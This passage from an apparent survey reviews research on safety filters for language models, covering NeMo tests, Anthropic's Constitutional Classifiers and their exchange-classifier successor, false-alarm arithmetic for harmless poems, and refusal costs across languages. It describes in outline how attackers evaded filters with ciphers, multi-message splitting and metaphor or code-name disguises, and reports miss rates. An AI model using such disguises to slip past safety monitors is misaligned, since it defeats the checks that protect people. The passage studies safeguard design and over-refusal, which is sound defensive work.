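A filter that classifies requests without restating them still needs a way to handle text it can't easily read. Broomfield and colleagues tested this kind of filter on requests written in a word-substitution cipher and split over several messages. With GPT-3.5, the NeMo filter flagged none of the harmless requests but missed 46% to 62% of the attacks, depending on whether it was given the earlier messages. With GPT-4, it missed no attacks but flagged 96.1% of the harmless requests.

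NeMo's policy in this test forbade "garbled language", and GPT-4 may have been better at applying that rule. The team's own simpler filter, which also used GPT-4, missed no attacks and flagged only 2.1% of the harmless requests. A filter's rules can therefore matter as much as the ability of its model. But the simpler filter also flagged 35.7% of harmless requests that contained toxic words, so it relied partly on those words.

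Splitting the requests across messages also made these filters look more reliable than they were, because one flagged message was enough to block the whole conversation. When attacks came in a single message, the GPT-4 version of NeMo missed 51.8% of them and the simpler filter missed 14.1%.

### Classifiers trained on varied examples

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained Anthropic's filters on deliberately varied text. The "constitution" lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model generates requests and answers of both kinds, and software alters them by translating, paraphrasing, applying known jailbreak techniques, and combining these changes. One filter checks the request, and another checks the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it partway through.

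These classifiers were designed only for weapons, including chemical and biological ones, so a poem asking for help with fraud or harassment would be outside their scope.

The first version was far too strict for ordinary use, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. It withstood an estimated 4,720 hours of attacks by outside testers. None of their 113 reports contained a method that got the model to answer all ten target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

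Sharma and colleagues then built a less strict version for chemical weapons and tested it on attacks that included kinds absent from its training. The attacks' success rate fell from 86% with ordinary safety training to under 5%. Adding more kinds of alteration to the training examples generally improved detection, which suggests that variety helps a filter generalize. But the alterations they describe are mainly translations, paraphrases, ciphers and jailbreak techniques, so the results don't show how well the classifiers would recognize a ballad or a request in Elizabethan English.

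The less strict version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 conversations, and increased computing costs by 23.7%. The classifiers affected chemists more, blocking 3.4% of harmless user conversations about chemistry in addition to the 3.6% that the model itself refused. They wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such errors, so part of the problem was a poor understanding of difficult chemistry.

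Some of the false alarms came from a deliberate rule that required the request classifier to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the content, and any conversation it found completely unintelligible. The rule blocks an obvious method of attack, but it also blocks people who make puzzles or invent languages for novels. Archaic English would usually be readable enough to avoid being flagged, but a rarely written dialect with improvised spelling might not be.

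### Reading the answer together with the request

A filter that checks only the answer can miss harm that depends on the request. If a user and a model agree to call yeast "the sleeper" and the oven "the sun", then "Wake the sleeper, then leave it under the sun" is a baking instruction, but a filter can't identify it as one without access to the agreement. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers had used metaphors, riddles and substitute names in this way to get past Anthropic's earlier classifiers.

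Such disguises can make the answers less accurate. Two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a hard set of science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The difference suggests that an attacker might find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

The team replaced the separate filters with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer alongside the request. Testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older design. The new rate is less than half the old one, but the difference could be due to chance. At the old rate, we would expect about 4 weaknesses in 226,000 attempts and would see 2 or fewer about one time in five.

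The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the older filters, so the final system uses it only on suspicious conversations. A linear probe first checks the main model's internal activations and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the exchange classifier. The system then combines both scores to decide whether to block the conversation. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts.

A probe could be well suited to verse because it uses the main model's own representation of a poem rather than a smaller model's interpretation. Zhao and colleagues found that a model's harmfulness signal can stay strong even when a jailbreak prevents refusal, and a probe could detect that signal. But a probe can't detect harm hidden in a metaphor if the main model doesn't represent that harm. Cunningham and colleagues also found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than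 the external classifiers did.

| System | Refusals | Extra computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| First version, 2025 | About 44% of traffic | Not reported |
| Chemical weapons version, 2025 | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | 23.7% |
| Two-stage system, 2026 | 0.05% of traffic | About 1% |

The 1% figure comes from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which also describes the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop in refusals. This comparison favours the new system, because the two figures come from different measurements and the classifiers covered different weapons. When Cunningham and colleagues ran a system of the older design themselves, it refused 0.073% of traffic, so the new one reduced refusals by about a third. The new system reduces computation much more, using only 3.5% as much as the older design.

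### Why most flagged poems could be harmless

When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter flags mostly harmless ones. Suppose a service receives 100,000 poems, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful poems and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The filter would flag 95 harmful poems and 1,998 harmless ones.

| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful poems | 100 | 95 |
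| Harmless poems | 99,900 | 1,998 |

The filter flags about 21 harmless poems for each harmful one. To reduce this to one harmless poem for each harmful one, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 2% to about 0.095%. If attackers used verse so often that 1 poem in 20 was harmful, the filter would flag 2.5 harmful poems for each harmless one, even at the 2% rate.

A second check can greatly reduce the number of harmless poems refused. Suppose it examines only the 2,093 flagged poems and blocks 90% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. The service then blocks about 86 harmful poems and 100 harmless ones. The total catch rate falls to 86%, but about 1,900 harmless poems that would have been refused now get an answer.

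This calculation assumes that the two checks don't tend to make the same mistakes. If both treat any extended metaphor as a code, the second will block many of the same harmless poems. Cunningham and colleagues found less overlap between the scores of their probe and an external classifier than between the scores of two external classifiers, which is one reason to combine different kinds of filter.

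Overall refusal rates can hide most of the effect on ordinary users. If 1 message in 1,000 is a poem and a filter wrongly blocks a fifth of all poems, it adds only 0.02 percentage points to the service's total refusal rate. A service could therefore refuse only 0.05% of all traffic and still treat a small group very poorly. To measure how a filter treats that group, a developer would need a lot of harmless text from it. Showing with reasonable confidence that a filter flags fewer than 0.1% of harmless poems would take a test of about 3,000 of them with none flagged.

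The test set should also include work with alarming subjects, since poets write about murder and suicide, and scholars study old herbals that list poisons. A filter that allows poems about spring could still block legitimate requests from many people who work with verse or old texts.

### Unequal costs across languages and dialects

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured how much safety training reduces helpfulness in different languages. They compared four open models with altered copies that lacked the refusal direction, using 300 harmless prompts that look harmful, in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. GPT-5 mini judged which of the two answers was more helpful, and the "safety cost" was the altered copy's win rate. The study did not test filters, but any safeguard developed mainly in English could also affect languages unequally.

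The table gives the average difference in this cost between the other five languages and English, in percentage points. The last column includes only pairs of answers of similar length, because a judge may prefer longer answers.

| Model | Cost compared with English | Answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.6 | −0.4 |
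| Qwen3 32B | −10.3 | −5.9 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that safeguards "consistently" burden users of other languages more than English users, but their results clearly show this in only two of the four models. In Qwen3, the safeguards burdened English users the most. The researchers attribute this to the safeguards often failing to activate in other languages, which also left users of those languages less protected.

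In a check on three models, the judge usually preferred the ordinary versions to copies with the refusal direction removed, with win rates of 68% in English and 56% in Korean. Removing the refusal direction had probably made the answers worse in other ways. The word "cost" can therefore mislead here too, because Korean users got a smaller benefit from the ordinary versions than English users did, not worse answers overall. Yoon and colleagues found only small differences between languages in how much the removal damaged performance on ordinary tasks, which makes the comparison between languages more credible than the absolute figures.

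Refusals explained most of the difference between languages on the hardest of the three prompt sets. On the other two, the models usually answered in every language but gave less useful detail in some. A developer who counts only refusals would miss this loss. A model could likewise answer a poem or a question in dialect, but vaguely, because the wording seems suspicious.

The study did not cover dialects, and the evidence on how filters treat them is thin. Automatic filters have removed African American English from pretraining data, which suggests that they can mistake a dialect for bad or offensive writing. The safety filter that Zaghouani and colleagues trained did worst on Moroccan Arabic, but its score doesn't separate false alarms from missed harmful prompts, so we can't tell from it how often the filter would block harmless requests in that dialect.
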